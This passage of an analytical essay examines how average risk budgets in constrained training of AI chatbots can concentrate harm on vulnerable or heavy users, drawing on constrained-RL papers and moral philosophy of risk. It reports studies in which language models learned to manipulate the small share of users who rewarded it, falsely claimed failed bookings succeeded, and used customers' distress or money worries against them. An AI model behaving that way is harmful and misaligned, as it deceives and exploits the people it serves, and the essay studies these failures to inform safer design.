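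Developers could also require the system to serve a minimum number of people. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) combines such a requirement with a ranking by estimated gain per unit of cost. If the chatbot must give full advice to at least 100,000 people and referrals to the rest, the budget of 2 deaths allows full advice for at most 5,263 members of group B. Fewer people are then over the limit, but each of them still bears twice the permitted risk.

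A budget on the actual total, and not just on its expected value, has the same weakness. Brantley and colleagues study such a budget, which the system must respect with high probability over all its episodes combined. This protects the developer against an unlucky year, but it still limits only the total.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that the best policy under a constraint on expected cost may behave too cautiously most of the time and catastrophically on rare occasions. Their alternative can penalise only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget. In a simulated driving task, it removed nearly all of that excess with a small loss of reward.

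This works when an episode's cost can take many values, such as the number of seconds a robot spends in a danger zone. It does not help when the cost is 1 for a death and 0 otherwise. Any penalty on such a cost also has only two values, so its average depends only on the overall death rate, and constraining that average just sets another average budget.

A developer could get around this by using the estimated chance of death in each conversation as the cost. A ceiling of 1 in a million per conversation would then keep anyone who has 100 conversations a year within the limit, but not someone who has 1,000.

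### The price of a cap

The per-person limit adds the requirement that $c_i x_i \le L$ for every person. Members of group B can then receive detailed advice in at most half of their conversations, which accounts for 1 expected death and 200,000 of the reward. The optimiser allocates the other expected death in the budget to group A, which allows detailed advice in about 10% of that group's conversations and adds 100,000 to the reward. The total reward falls from 400,000 to 300,000, while expected deaths stay at 2.

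A third possibility is a chatbot that cannot tell the groups apart and so gives everyone detailed advice equally often. Within the same budget, it could give that advice in about 17% of conversations.

| Policy, each with 2 expected deaths a year | Risk to each person in A | Risk to each person in B | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget only | 0 | 1 in 5,000 | 400,000 |
| Total budget and per-person limit | 1 in 990,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
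| Same treatment for everyone | 1 in 595,000 | 1 in 29,750 | 234,000 |

The chatbot that treats everyone the same keeps group B well within the limit only because it lacks the information to tell users apart. A developer who improved its ability to recognise seriously ill users, and changed nothing else, would push those users over the limit. With a cap, the same information raises the reward from 234,000 to 300,000 while everyone stays within the limit.

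The reward lost to the cap depends on how good the next best use of the risk is. If a year of advice to a member of group B earned 22 instead of 40, the cap would reduce the total reward from 220,000 to 210,000, a loss of less than 5%. If it earned 400, the loss would be 47.5%. The loss always stays below 50%, because the cap lets group B keep half of its advice. Enforcing the cap during training requires an extra penalty on the risk to people who reach the limit, on top of the common penalty on everyone's risk.

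The cap also takes advice away from the people it protects. Each member of group B loses half of the reward, and group A gains. If the reward measures how much the advice helps, some members of group B might prefer the higher risk. ICRP's dose limits allow for such cases by exempting the medical exposure of patients. If the reward measures something else, such as how long people keep chatting, losing it may do them no harm.

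### When the risk falls on vulnerable people

Group B came first because its reward was high enough to outweigh its risk. Without that advantage, an average budget with correctly measured risks steers a policy away from fragile people. The same advice is 20 times as dangerous to someone in group B as to someone in group A, so it uses 20 times as much of the budget and must earn more than 20 times the reward to come first.

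If it earned only 10 times as much, group B would come last. The chatbot would spend the whole budget on group A and refer everyone in group B to a doctor. This would protect people in group B from bad advice, but it would also withhold the service from the people who may need it most.

An average budget leads an optimiser to exploit vulnerable people only if the reward rises with vulnerability faster than the risk does, or if the measured cost leaves out part of the risk to them.

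#### Rewards that rise with vulnerability

The reward may rise for a good reason, for example when advice is worth more to someone who is seriously ill. It can also rise because vulnerable people are easier to please or influence. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that chatbots trained on simulated approval ratings learned to manipulate the 2% of users who rewarded manipulation, while behaving properly with the rest.

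Emotional attachment could have a similar effect. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened attachment to the chatbot. If a developer rewarded a system for high ratings or return visits, these users would probably generate more reward than others. Developers can also reward a system for discouraging attachment, and OpenAI says it trains its models to encourage such users to connect with other people.

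#### Costs that leave out part of the risk

Graders may miss the danger to vulnerable people because they don't know whom a response is for. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested this with questions about health and personal finance. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another language model score each answer's safety from 1 to 7. The grader scored each answer once without information about the user and once with a user profile written by someone with professional experience in the field.

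When the grader had no profile of the user, it scored the answers about 5, or "safe". When it had the profile, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, the scores without a profile were about right or slightly too harsh. The gap narrowed but did not close when users included up to five facts about themselves in their questions.

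The size of the gap is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check the grader against human experts. The gap was in the same direction for all three models and both subjects. If a developer used scores without profiles as the cost, the average budget would understate the risk to vulnerable people.

A small error of this kind can reverse the ranking. Suppose a year of advice to a member of group B earns a reward of 1.1 instead of 40, barely more than in group A. With the risk measured correctly, group B would rank last, with a reward of 5,500 per expected death against 100,000 for group A. But if the grader is given only the chatbot's replies and puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 for everyone, the measured ratio for group B becomes 110,000, and it ranks first.

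If the policy can recognise group B from what people have written earlier, it gives everyone in the group detailed advice, at a true risk of 1 in 5,000 each. The developer records only 0.1 expected deaths from this advice, which leaves 1.9 of the budget for group A. The recorded total is 2 expected deaths a year, but the true total is 3.9, with more than half in group B.

Estimated costs can also be too low when the errors are random. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a policy trained to keep estimated costs low will favour actions whose costs are underestimated. The estimates for the actions it chooses will therefore be too low on average, even if the errors average zero over all actions.

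Suppose the service has many small groups of users with the same true risk and the same reward. The developer's estimates of risk are 50% too low for half of the groups and 50% too high for the others. The ranking puts the groups with low estimates first. If those groups use up the whole budget, the developer records 2 expected deaths when the true expected number is 4. Larger errors make this gap wider, and they are more likely for small or unusual groups because the developer has less data about them.

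Wu and colleagues reduce the problem by training several cost estimators and using their average plus a margin that grows with their disagreement. This margin would move poorly understood groups down the invented service's ranking, so they would face less risk but also get less advice. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that underestimated costs still often lead to violations in most methods that learn from data gathered by earlier versions of a policy.

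### Heavy users

So far everyone has had 100 conversations a year. Suppose instead that 10,000 people account for half of the 100 million conversations. They have 5,000 each, or about 14 a day, and everyone else has about 50 a year. If every conversation carries the same risk of 2 in 100 million, each heavy user's annual risk is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, while everyone else's is about 1 in a million.

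Ranking by reward per unit of risk does not prevent this. Having twice as many conversations with someone doubles both the reward and the risk, so the number of conversations cancels out of the ratio. An optimiser that uses only the total therefore scores 5,000 conversations spread over 100 people no higher than 5,000 with one person.

Heavy users may also face more risk in each conversation. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation gets longer. If heavy users also had longer conversations, and this doubled the risk in each one, their yearly risk would rise to 1 in 5,000. Expected deaths among heavy users would then use up the whole budget of 2, so the service could stay within it only if everyone else's conversations carried no risk.

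When the risk per conversation is the same for everyone, breaking down the average by age, illness or any other characteristic will not reveal the heavy users.

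## Evidence from trained models and real services

### From every answer to the average

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought constrained training to language models. They wanted to limit how harmful every answer could be, but settled for a limit on the average. They adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers used these judgements to train two scoring models, one for an answer's reward and one for its cost, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

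Their stated goal was the highest average reward subject to

$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y \text{ the model might give.}$$

They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning because it has to hold for every answer a model could give to a prompt. So they replaced it with an average budget, $\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d$, and chose $d$ to control how often the model gives harmful answers.

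The substitute worked well by the usual measure. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to a set of test prompts harmful, but only 2.45% after the third round. The constraint does not explain the whole drop, because from the second round on the researchers also looked for prompts that provoked harmful answers and added them to the training.

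In the third round, the model was already safe enough on average, so training mostly kept harmlessness steady and improved helpfulness. An average budget is designed so that the multiplier falls once the average is low enough, which leaves little pressure to fix the remaining harmful answers.

### A safe average with many unsafe answers

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues give an example of safety compensation, in which very safe answers offset unsafe ones. A model answers two prompts, and its answers have safety costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

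The way the cost model works helps to explain the problem. Dai and colleagues train it so that the chance of an annotator labelling an answer harmful is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-C}} .$$

A cost of 5 then means a 99.3% chance that an answer is harmful, and a cost of −10 means a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The two chances average about 50%, but the average cost of −2.5 corresponds to a chance of less than 8%. Lowering one answer's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its chance of being harmful by less than one percentage point, yet it allows another answer that is almost certainly harmful within the budget. A developer could avoid this by averaging the chances instead of the costs.

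Peng and colleagues looked for the same effect in training. In one set of runs, the starting model already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did not make it safer. They also trained Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, chosen so that its average cost started above, near or below zero, and repeated each run five times. After training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe. Only a few were unsafe after training with their own method, which penalises each unsafe answer and gives no credit for very safe ones.

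They then compared finished models on a separate set of test prompts, using the cost model to score the answers.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Share of answers scored safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | Penalty on each unsafe answer | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic instruction training only | 7.51 | 41.6% |
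| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Penalty on each unsafe answer | −12.43 | 91.5% |

After Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B's average cost was well below the budget of zero, but the model gave unsafe answers to 23% of the prompts. The average was still informative, since the models with lower averages also gave fewer unsafe answers.

The share of safe answers also varied widely with the kind of prompt. When Peng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the Alpaca-7B model trained with Safe RLHF, GPT-4o rated 81% of its answers safe on a sample from the same source as the training prompts, 66% on malicious instructions, 43% on requests for hateful content and 22% on physical safety. One physical safety prompt asked for a reason to hold soda in one's mouth for an hour to remove plaque. Compensation cannot explain all of this variation, because the budget never covered the last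 three kinds of prompt. Even the model trained with a penalty on each unsafe answer scored only 49% on physical safety.

These experiments used small models, and the cost model that scored the answers in the table had also guided the training. GPT-4o also graded the same method higher, so the result is less likely to be an artefact of the scoring. But the comparison on Alpaca-7B is somewhat unfair to Safe RLHF, because it used the model from the first of Dai and colleagues' three rounds.

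Safety compensation is a different fault from the concentration of risk on a few people. It requires negative costs, whereas risk can become concentrated under any budget that allows some harm. Peng and colleagues counted unsafe answers but not the people who received them, so their results could fit a service that spreads unsafe answers evenly across users or one that gives them all to the same users.

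### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Williams and colleagues examined which users get harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety, and trained it further to earn high ratings from simulated users.

The clearest results come from simulated therapy conversations. Each user described a temptation, such as gambling, smoking or theft, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct replied. A second copy of the model then played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups, generated new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

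Some of the users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could get a high rating from them. The model's input did not include this label, but each message came with a short background on the user. These backgrounds described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as people who made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and to give everyone else proper advice. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. A trained model called the plan clever and advised replacing the stock carefully so nobody would notice.

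Because the word "gullible" might make gameable users too easy to identify, Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one test, the backgrounds differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, faster than it had with the original backgrounds. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.

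In another test, all conversations started the same way, so the model could only tell users apart by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Removing personal information from a system's input may therefore reduce targeting without preventing it, and some of the harm falls on people who did not give the high ratings.

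#### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the data.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but it led to subtler manipulation in a separate test where the chatbot was supposed to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. The filter stopped this lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

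Standard tests also did not detect the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on published benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adding safety examples could even improve a model's scores while the model continued to harm gameable users in the therapy conversations. The benchmarks contain few of the cues that set off the behaviour, and an average score would dilute the harm even if they contained more.

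#### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment by Williams and colleagues supports one part of the argument, that a model can learn to identify a small group of people from indirect cues and treat them differently when this earns more reward. It does not test whether an average cost budget makes a model concentrate harm, because the researchers did not impose one.

An average cost budget might not have prevented the harm to gameable users. If every conversation with a gameable user were harmful and no other conversation were, 2% of all conversations would be harmful. That is below the 2.45% harmful rate that remained after Safe RLHF, although the two figures come from different prompts and judges.

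All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people would give such ratings. It seems plausible that someone who wants permission to keep gambling would do so, but the experiment did not estimate how many people would. Larger models are not obviously immune, since Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from the simulated ratings.

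### Later tests of targeting

Ratings from real users can mislead training too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system trained to predict and maximise users' positive reactions. In live comparisons with an existing model, it received significantly more positive feedback, but the researchers also found that optimising for this feedback gave the model ways to game it. The overall result doesn't establish that the gaming affected vulnerable users.

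In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models for such targeting, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google. They gave the models hidden instructions instead of training them on ratings. In one scenario, an airline offers a customer a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and the customer mentions being very short of money. Without hidden instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the airline secretly instructed it to promote the voucher, the model used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

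The researchers built 540 scenarios of this kind and collected 619,600 replies. For each model, they first recorded which of two options it recommended by default, then instructed it to promote the other one. Customers disclosed either a vulnerability or its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". Let $e$ be the share of replies that use the customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure to accept the promoted option. The targeting effect is

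$$\tau = (e_{\text{vulnerable}}^{\text{goal}} - e_{\text{vulnerable}}^{\text{no goal}}) - (e_{\text{control}}^{\text{goal}} - e_{\text{control}}^{\text{no goal}}) .$$

A positive $\tau$ means that the hidden goal increased exploitation more for vulnerable customers than for the others.

Twelve of the 15 models targeted customers who were distressed or short of money. Across the nine open-source models, distress made exploitation 6.7 percentage points more likely, and money worries made it 10.4 points more likely. In the newest Google model tested, the increases were 19.4 and 21.6 points. But the open-source models were slightly less likely to exploit customers who said they knew little about the subject, and having nobody to talk to made no clear difference.

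Two OpenAI models showed no significant positive targeting. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the hidden goal. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in 31.3% of replies when given a plain instruction, but was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than other customers. A model can therefore have information about a person's troubles without targeting that person.

Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect exploitative replies. On replies from the open-source models, their classifier missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, depending on the vulnerability, and 8% to 16% of those to comparison customers. A developer who measured cost with such a classifier would undercount harm to the people most exposed to it.

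The study shows that many current models will use a disclosed weakness against a customer without special training. However, the scenarios were synthetic, each with one message and two options, and nobody measured whether real customers would follow the advice. The models' goal also came from an instruction, so the study does not show that training on ratings would produce the same behaviour.

### Treatments that are best on average

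A treatment policy can achieve the best average outcome and still leave some patients worse off than another treatment would have. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) illustrates this with four patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30, but in four of the eight decisions the patient would have done better on medication. Switching everyone to medication at the second point lowers the total to 18 + 11 = 29 and reduces the number of decisions in which the other treatment would have been better for the patient from four to two.

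Li and colleagues define harm as a worse outcome than the same patient would have had with a reference treatment. Individual risk involves no such comparison, so a patient with a dangerous illness could face a high individual risk under the best available treatment without being harmed in this sense.

Li and colleagues applied the idea to data on HIV treatment, with 8,916 patients followed monthly for five years. The patients are synthetic, although the paper calls the dataset real-world. They trained one policy to maximise the average outcome and others to maximise the outcome minus a penalty on the estimated harm rate. The results below assume that a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are uncorrelated, given the recorded information about that patient.

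| Policy | Average outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment choices in the data | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| Best average outcome | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Penalty of 3 on the harm rate | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| Penalty of 7 on the harm rate | 5.095 | 6.5% |

The smaller penalty more than halved the harm rate and reduced the average outcome by 12%. The policy trained only on the average outcome still had better outcomes and caused less harm than the treatment choices in the data. Optimising an average can therefore leave some people worse off than they could have been, while still harming fewer people than current practice.

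The harm rates depend on an assumption about how patients' outcomes under the two treatments are correlated. No data can test this assumption, because nobody observes the same patient under both treatments. Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome by 1 and outcomes under either treatment have a standard deviation of 1. If the two outcomes are perfectly correlated, everyone gains 1 and nobody is harmed. If they are uncorrelated, Li and colleagues' formula gives a harm rate of 24%.

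The penalties reduced the estimated harm in repeat analyses with three different correlations. But the reported harm rate for the unpenalised policy is 26.8% in all three cases, although the formula depends on the correlation. The comparison therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

Their penalty also does not control how harm is distributed among patients. The harm rate is an average over patients and decisions, so a ceiling on it is another average budget. A policy with a harm rate of 6.5% could spread that harm evenly or impose most of it on one group.

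### Vulnerable users of a real service

OpenAI has published some of the few figures on how many vulnerable people use a large AI service. It estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts these shares at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

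The user base has since grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimates of how many are in distress. If the shares had stayed the same, the numbers would have risen to about 1.35 million and 630,000.

These estimates are sensitive to small errors because the conditions are rare. OpenAI says it must accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania and the system detects all of them, wrongly flagging 0.07% of the other users would roughly double the estimate. Missed cases would lower it. The groups also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

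More importantly, these are counts of vulnerable people. Many of them would have been in distress even if they had never used ChatGPT, and a good response might help them. Estimating the risk to these users also requires knowing how often the chatbot responds badly to them and how often a bad response leads to injury or death.

OpenAI estimates that an update to its model reduced undesirable responses in live conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the remaining risk would differ tenfold. OpenAI also published failure rates on tests made of unusually difficult conversations, but it warns that these don't represent ordinary use. What counts as a bad response is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated the responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the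 time.

There is some evidence that the harm is uneven. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a review by psychiatrists and AI researchers, cites two studies from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence. A subset of the most isolated participants accounted for these outcomes. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the link does not show that the chatbots caused the loneliness. Dohnány and colleagues also mention press reports of suicide and delusions, and similar patterns among their own patients, but caution that causes are hard to infer from such cases.

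Vulnerable people may often also be heavy users. People with psychosis may form confident beliefs from little evidence, which could make a chatbot's agreement more dangerous for them in any one conversation. People with psychiatric diagnoses are also more often isolated, and isolation tends to lead to longer and more frequent conversations. If both effects are real, they multiply, because the same person faces more risk in each conversation and spends more time in conversation. OpenAI's estimates cannot show this because they count the people who show signs of distress in a given week, but not how often the same people return.

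## Whether it matters who bears the risk when the total is the same

Two activities each cause two expected deaths a year. The first exposes each of 10,000 people to a 2 in 10,000 risk, and the second exposes each of a million people to a 2 in a million risk. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on each person's annual risk rules out the first and permits the second. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about whether there is a moral reason to treat the two activities differently.

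### The case for counting only expected deaths

The argument that only the total matters has three premises:

1. A policy is good or bad because of what happens to people as a result.
2. Each death is equally bad, whoever dies and however many others die.
3. When the result is uncertain, the value of a policy is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

If two policies differ only in the deaths they cause, the one with fewer expected deaths is then better. The expected number of deaths is the sum of everyone's individual risks of death, even when the deaths are not independent, so how the risk is divided makes no difference.

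The law professor Matthew Adler defends the use of expected values in *Why De Minimis?* (2007), calling it the best available account of how to choose under uncertainty for anyone who judges policies by their consequences. He shows that it leaves no room for a cut-off. Let $P$ be the probability of some harm under a policy, $V_1$ the expected value if the harm happens and $V_0$ the expected value if it doesn't. The policy's value is

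$$P\,V_1 + (1-P)\,V_0 .$$

As $P$ rises from just below 1 in 10,000 to just above it, the value changes only slightly. Adler thinks only human limitations could justify thresholds. A threshold might save officials time, or a clear rule might be easier to enforce than a vague one. He doubts that enforcement would be easier, because experts can dispute the risk estimate that decides whether someone has complied.

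The premise that every death counts equally is more open to challenge. Adler notes that a person can judge policies by their consequences and still give extra weight to the worst off. In *Risk Equity*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi defends the premise on grounds of fairness. He argues that regulators should equalise the cost per life saved instead of the level of risk, which would save more lives. HSE's ceiling could require the £50,000 machine guard even though it costs £50 million per death prevented, and the people whom the same money would have saved elsewhere could call that unfair too.

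### Each person's claim

Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, rejects this kind of adding up. It holds that an action is right only if it can be justified to everyone affected. Any one person's strongest objection decides the matter, and many weak objections cannot combine to outweigh it.

In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes and annoy millions of viewers. Most people think he should be rescued no matter how many people are watching. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, traces this view to the "separateness of persons". On this account, adding up the viewers' annoyance treats them as one very annoyed being, when no such being exists.

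Risk complicates contractualism because almost any policy that affects millions of people will probably kill someone. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the dilemma. If people's objections to a policy depend on what actually happens to them, most public policy becomes hard to justify. If their objections depend only on their prospects beforehand, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis.

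In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick judges risks by each person's prospects. On his view, a person's objection to a risk of death is their objection to certain death, scaled down by the probability of dying. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) explains the view with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless a government produces one of three vaccines.

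| Vaccine | Effect | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child, but the virus paralyses one of each child's legs | 0 |
| 2 | Gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 |
| 3 | Cures 999,000 children and fails for 1,000 whom doctors can already name | 1,000 |

Someone who counts only deaths has no reason to prefer the second vaccine to the third. Frick ranks the second first and the third last, because under the third 1,000 children can object to certain death, while under the second nobody can object to more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. For the same reason, he would have to prefer a risk of 2 in a million for each of a million people to a risk of 2 in 10,000 for each of 10,000 people, all else being equal.

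This argument supports spreading risk, but it doesn't establish a fixed ceiling. The second vaccine gives each child a risk of death ten times as high as HSE's yearly ceiling for the public. A regulator who applied that ceiling rigidly would have to choose the first vaccine, which would leave a million children with a paralysed leg. If life with a paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as life in full health, as Rüger assumes for illustration, the first vaccine is worth 8 out of 10 to each child and the second is worth 9.99, so applying the ceiling would make every child's prospects worse.

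A ceiling on each person's risk has more appeal when the costs of protection fall on other people. *Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (2024) quotes Finkel and Johnson, who imagine charging 100 million people $1 each to remove a 1 in 100 risk of death that 1,000 people each face. They say a traditional cost-benefit analysis would reject this plan, but that depends on the value the analysis puts on a life, since the plan costs $10 million for each expected death it prevents. A contractualist can support the plan without knowing that value, because nobody's objection to losing $1 is nearly as strong as an objection to a 1% risk of death.

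#### When the numbers matter

Deciding only by the strength of individual claims can lead to many more deaths. In another of Frick's examples, a miner named Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 future workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. That would prevent two expected deaths, but Frick would rescue Jones because no future worker has an objection as strong as his.

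With 1,000 future workers, the rescue would lead to 20 expected deaths. Rüger reports that Frick thinks his own theory "goes too far" here and would also count the total loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory doesn't explain much if it has to be supplemented this way whenever it gives the wrong answer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, also concludes that the approach captures something important about people at high risk but may not be a complete ethics of risk.

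*Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) argues that ordinary activities always impose some risk on somebody, so a morality that ignored how many people are affected would rule out all action. This is a strong objection to using individual claims as the only test, but a much weaker one to a regulator who limits each person's risk and also counts the total.

### Keeney's result

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney concluded in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that someone who prefers equal risks and judges outcomes only by the number of deaths must be willing to gamble with lives. The simplest case has two people, Ann and Ben, and one expected death.

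| Option | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies for certain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each has an independent risk of one half | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Let $u(k)$ be the value of an outcome with $k$ deaths. Preferring the equal risks means that

$$\tfrac14 u(0)+\tfrac12 u(1)+\tfrac14 u(2) > u(1), \quad\text{or}\quad u(0)-u(1) > u(1)-u(2) .$$

The first death must therefore matter more than the second. Someone who especially wants to avoid multiple deaths believes the second matters more, so they have to prefer Ann's certain death.

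The conflict isn't limited to risks of one half. If Ann's risk is $p$ and Ben's is $q$, the expected value is

$$u(0)-(p+q)\,[u(0)-u(1)] + pq\,[u(0)-2u(1)+u(2)] .$$

When the total $p+q$ is fixed, only $pq$, the chance that both die, depends on how the risk is split. It is largest when the two risks are equal.

Victor Tadros, a philosopher whose argument Steuwer discusses, considers a choice with the same numbers and prefers the gamble because it avoids making a death certain. Steuwer replies that a death is just as bad for the person who dies no matter how many others die. If that is right, the two options are equally good in terms of the number of deaths, and any reason to prefer one must come from how it treats Ann and Ben.

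Most people seem to prefer one certain death to independent risks with the same expected number of deaths. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) compared the certain death of one person among $N$ with an independent risk of $1/N$ for everyone. In a large population, the independent risks give a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do. The results suggest that a majority cared more about avoiding multiple deaths than about equity. But the person certain to die was unidentified, so respondents could have regarded everyone's risk as equal under both options. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether people would let Ann die to avoid a risk to Ben.

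#### How much the conflict matters

Keeney's conflict almost disappears at the levels of risk that regulators usually deal with. If Ann alone bears a risk of 2 in 10,000, there is no chance that she and Ben both die. If they each bear 1 in 10,000, the chance that both die is 1 in 100 million. For both activities at the start of this section, the chance of six or more deaths in a year is about 1.7%, provided the deaths are independent.

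A shared cause has a far larger effect. Steuwer compares three imaginary hazards in a California of 40 million people. Each hazard exposes every person to a 1 in 40 million risk.

| Hazard | Chance that anyone dies | Deaths if anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| A giant roulette wheel picks one person to kill | 100% | 1 |
| A separate gun is aimed at each person, and each fires at random | 63% | Usually 1 or 2 |
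| A gas either turns toxic or stays harmless | 1 in 40 million | 40 million |

All three also have the same total of one expected death. Neither a per-person limit nor a total budget distinguishes between them, so a regulator who wants to avoid catastrophes needs a separate rule.

### Before and after a random draw

If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben dies, each has a risk of one half and exactly one of them dies. Keeney's conflict doesn't arise, because the two risks are no longer independent. However, a person who looks only at the number of deaths would see no difference between tossing the coin and choosing Ann to die.

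The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair society should distinguish between the two options. He was criticising John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives a form of utilitarianism partly from the assumption that society should maximise an expected value. In Ann and Ben's case, Diamond's argument implies that the toss is fairer because it gives Ann a chance to live.

Defenders of Harsanyi can answer with the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if one option is just as good as another however an uncertain event turns out, the two are equally good before the event. If the coin picks Ann, the result is the same as choosing her outright, and if it picks Ben, the result is equally bad, as long as nothing else distinguishes the two people. By this reasoning, tossing the coin is no better than choosing Ann.

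Adler's *Risk Equity* (2008) takes this side and shows that measured inequality can depend on whether one measures risks beforehand or outcomes afterwards. One standard measure divides the standard deviation by the mean. When Ann is certain to die, the two people's risks are 1 and 0, and the measure is 1. When a coin toss decides who dies, both risks are one half and the measure is 0. Afterwards, however, one person is dead and the other alive in both cases, so the measure is 1 in both. Adler thinks inequality should be measured afterwards.

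He also appeals to consistency over time. Once the coin has picked Ann, the choice is again between her certain death and a toss. If the first toss was fairer than choosing her, a second toss would seem fairer too, and so on without end. A defender of Diamond can reply that Ann has already had her chance. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the fairness of a death depend on how it came about, which a count of deaths doesn't include.

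Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, treat the fairness of the process and how fairly the eventual deaths are distributed as separate considerations. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defends judging by outcomes against Diamond but also examines how to account for fairness before the outcome is known.

#### A yearly draw

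The same disagreement arises when the draw hands out a risk instead of a death. Each year, a policy picks 10,000 people at random from a population of 1,000,000 and exposes them to a 2 in 10,000 risk of death. Before the draw, each person's risk is

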